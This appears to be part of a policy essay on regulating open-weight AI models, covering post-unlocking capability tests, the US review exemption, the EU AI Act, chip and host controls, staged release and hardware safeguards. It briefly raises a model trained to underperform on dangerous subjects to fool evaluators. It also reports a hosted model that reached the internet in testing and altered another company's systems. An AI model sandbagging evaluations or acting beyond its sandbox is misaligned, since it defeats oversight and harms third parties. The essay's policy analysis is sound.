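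### Ability after unlocking

Testing what a model can do after its safety training is removed takes away developers' incentive to leave out safeguards, because a base model would score about as high as an assistant stripped of its safety training. Developers would still have an incentive to filter the training data.

The test asks a lot of evaluators, who would have to:

1. Get the weights before release and record a digital fingerprint of the files, so that they can later check that the developer published the same model.
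2. Remove the refusals by several methods and keep the version that lost the least ability.
3. Retrain the model on dangerous material, and give it relevant papers, a web browser and other tools.
4. Set it questions and tasks that the developer has never seen, and have experts judge whether its answers would work.
5. Compare the results with those of the strongest models already public.

OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss, so a well-funded company can do it. A government agency would find it harder, especially where the danger depends on what people can do with the answers. It could not repeat the $1.9 million laboratory trial for every release, but it could run automated tests on every model above a compute threshold and reserve expensive trials for models that came close to the limit.

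Evaluators must also decide which dangers to test for. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons. The National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools, such as those that design proteins, and saw little immediate danger. RAND, a research organisation, focused on general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. Both found that making a weapon still took a lot of expertise. A regulator who read only one report might test the wrong kind of model. Özcan and colleagues suggest pairing government AI institutes with security agencies, so that evaluators can use classified knowledge of weapons without publishing it.

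A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on dangerous subjects while keeping the knowledge, but the evaluators would probably restore its performance when they retrained it themselves. The developer might have more success publishing a weak model first and then a small add-on file that supplied the missing skill. The rule would therefore have to treat a developer's later additions as part of the model. Even an honest developer's model can become more dangerous after release, as people build better tools around it, so the limit would need a margin for error.

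### Proof of a durable safeguard

A government could instead require a licence unless the developer proved that a safeguard survived retraining up to some budget. Outside testers would try to break the safeguard. Nobody has convincingly shown that a model's refusals can survive retraining, so this rule would cover almost every open-weight model available today, including harmless ones. The filtered large model would probably meet the standard for biology, but it might still need a licence if it was good at hacking.

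A developer could game this test by choosing attacks that its defence handles well, so the regulator would have to choose them.

The regulator could spare harmless models by demanding proof only from developers whose models scored above the ability limit. But a safeguard that lasted would already have kept the model's score low when evaluators attacked it. The two tests therefore differ mainly in the burden of proof: under the ability test, officials have to show that the unlocked model is dangerous, while under the safeguard test, the developer has to show that the model is safe. The ability test is closer to the First Amendment protections that Vagle wants in any licensing of weights, which put the burden on officials.

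### The American review and its exemption

The US government already reviews some models before release, but it exempts open-weight models, for which the timing matters most. President Trump's June 2026 order gives officials access to certain models in the 30 days before release, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. Officials discussed the details with AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed American models whose benchmark results show state-of-the-art hacking ability. Companies submit these models voluntarily, although executives said skipping the review would be risky.

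The framework does at least use a model's ability as its trigger, but how well it does so is hard to judge without the text. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that it was still unpublished in September. Ramkumar's sources expected companies and officials to disagree about what counts as state of the art.

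The exemption gets priorities backwards, because a company can still repair or withdraw a hosted model after release. Xinhua adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply. Such a review would help if it took place before the next version was released, but it would be too late for a version people had already downloaded.

The best defence of the exemption is that American open-weight models have been weaker than the leading hosted ones, so exempting them adds little risk for now. An August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press gives an example of how this could change. During security testing, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. According to the article, publishing the weights should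 not excuse the new version from the tests a hosted model would face.

One objection is that people can remove an open model's safeguards after a review. The article replies that fine-tuning can also remove a closed model's safeguards. A better reply is that reviewers should assume the safeguards are gone.

The article argues that the government must be able to ban models that fail the review, or the review will have no force. It accepts that a ban could not reach every copy, but notes that governments also ban guns and images of child abuse without stopping every offender. Most people download open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on American cloud services, and both are subject to American law. A ban would therefore deter casual users and ordinary companies. It would do less to stop a capable group with its own processors, so the article recommends that the US seek China's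 cooperation, with access to the American market as an incentive.

### Testing first, restricting later

The same month, Just Security published a proposal that starts with Chinese models. The government would test them, publish the results, write standards based on the tests, and only then restrict models. The proposal's author led AI diplomacy at the State Department and saw CAISI finish testing DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release. The results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The author estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

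The standards would be voluntary at first. Cloud companies might adopt them to satisfy customers, and federal agencies could later write them into contracts, as they did with guidelines for protecting sensitive government information. If the test results then justified restrictions, the Commerce Department could use them to define which technology to restrict. It could model the restrictions on its January 2025 rule on Chinese connected vehicles, which banned a category of technology from suppliers under Chinese or Russian control.

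This is a sensible order of work, but the proposed tests don't measure what a criminal could do with a model after unlocking it. They cover how easily the model gives in to jailbreaks, whether it obeys malicious instructions hidden in text, whether it contains backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off), and whether it repeats an adversary's propaganda. These all matter to a company that wants to use a model safely, but the ordinary large model in the example could pass every test and still score 0.81 once someone had spent $500 unlocking it. The proposal treats a model that passes as safe, so it would need to add a test of the model's abilities after unlocking.

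### Plans for legislation

Neither proposal is law, but several people want Congress to require testing. In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory safety tests of the most advanced models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models*.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI may be used to build better AI, and controls on the overall pace of development. The essay argues that whether people can misuse a model depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That fits a hosted model such as Claude better than an open-weight one, whose users can remove the safeguards. For open-weight models, the law would have to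 state that risk assessments cover the model with its safeguards removed.

The politics may be shifting, as Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. However, Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

A law would also need institutions that don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a plan that OpenAI published in June and found that most of the thresholds were still undefined and most of the organisations that would do the assessing had not been set up. It also found that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one. Only the power to block is of much use for an open-weight model.

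### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act already puts duties on the developers of powerful open-weight models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models below that level. The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, but under Article 53 this exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Developers of those models, open or closed, have the same main duties: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure.

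The Act therefore avoids the American exemption. But its coverage depends on compute, and by the estimate above Kimi K3 might fall below the threshold, in which case the Act would cover it only if the Commission added it. The Act also requires adversarial testing but does not specify that evaluators must first remove a model's refusals. According to Özcan and colleagues, the voluntary code that helps developers comply acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. Its guidance for developers focuses on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

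Someone who removes a model's refusals in Europe generally takes on none of the developer's duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes responsible for it only if the change is large, and the suggested threshold is a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 70B, that would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a million times the compute used to remove its refusals. Vinicius Santana Gomes calls this a blind spot in the 2026 paper *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The gap is real, but pursuing thousands of hobbyists would be hard, and the gap matters less if the original developer has to account for others' modifications when assessing the model.

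### Controls on chips, hosts and access

Once a model's weights are public, the controls that still work are those on the computers that run it and the companies that rent out those computers.

| Control | Effect before publication | Effect after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Licence based on ability | Can stop the release | None on existing copies |
| Chip controls | Can delay training | Limit some large-scale use, but hardly affect unlocking |
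| Duties on hosts | Little | Limit use through regulated hosts |
| Staged release | Limits who has the weights | None |
| Safeguards in hardware | Could record training | Could limit use on new chips |

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule controls access to chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the department had decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent processors abroad that it was not allowed to buy. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule requires a licence for chips when a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies such companies with a total processing performance of more than 12 million.

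Total processing performance multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At an assumed 40 percent of full speed, 760 such chips would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need nearly 11 months to complete a training run of 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, the rough estimate for Kimi K3. The rule could therefore slow a Chinese developer's next large model a good deal. But a compressed copy of K3 fits on 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so even a Chinese company could run or unlock it while staying far below the limit. This part of the rule would not cover a criminal based elsewhere.

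The chip export rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, according to its text as quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic considers chip controls the most direct way to keep China behind the United States, and expects them to help with misuse too, by holding back models that American law cannot reach. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, is more doubtful, calling chip restrictions "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese firms to replace American suppliers. Even if the restrictions only delay those firms, the delay would give defenders more time.

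Published models are easier to control through hosts, the companies that provide access to them. Stout argues that hosts may be able to prevent misuse most cheaply, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use. A law could require them to check who their customers are, run a safety classifier and refuse to serve copies whose safety training has been removed.

Companies that host models currently promise little about testing them. Just Security found that Microsoft was the only major provider that had publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including open-weight Chinese ones, and it leaves risk assessment to the customer.

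Duties on hosts would work best for the largest models, which few people can run themselves. These duties would not bind foreign hosts, though Congress could extend them abroad to some extent. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* notes that the wording of the House bill of that name includes services on which a customer can fine-tune or operate an AI model. If the bill became law, the Commerce Department might be able to regulate a foreign host because it uses advanced chips, even if the model it serves is free to download.

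### Staged release

A developer can also give the weights to a few people first. Özcan and colleagues propose letting only vetted researchers download a model that is too dangerous for general release but useful to science. Medical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way, with security conditions. Other researchers could use a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can experiment with the model without receiving its weights.

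This preserves much of the research that a flat refusal would block, including research on unlocking. It also gives defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers get the model. But it doesn't help a business that wants its own copy, and somebody has to pay for the vetting and the computers. The protection also ends if one researcher leaks the file. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly under any scheme.

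### Safeguards built into chips

Gomes argues that governments should regulate the hardware instead of the distribution of weights. One proposal, FlexHEG, would enclose each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks whether the owner is following agreed rules. The chip could then prove, for example, that a training run stayed below a certain size, without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

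- Chips would keep a signed record of any training run above a compute threshold.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware that prevents unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report regularly to an oversight body, and would lose some capability if they failed to.

The record of training runs would not include unlocking, which takes too little computing to reach the threshold. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many students and small businesses that fine-tune models for harmless reasons.

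The rule against copying would reach further, but it is hard to see how a developer could obey it and still let anyone download the model. For the most capable models, it would work much like a ban on open release. Gomes also mentions limiting how much computing a chip can do for unapproved work. Unlike most other controls, this could restrict the use of an unlocked model after release, but it would also restrict everyone else who wanted to run a model privately.

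None of this is ready. Most existing secure hardware protects ordinary processors, but AI chips ran DeepSeek models about 12 times as fast on average in one test. The full safeguards would mainly go into new chips, and would require Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them, to cooperate. Gomes compares the change to phasing out leaded petrol, where governments set stricter standards for new production and accepted a long transition. Someone who already owns a rack of today's processors could keep running an unlocked model on them until the hardware wore out.
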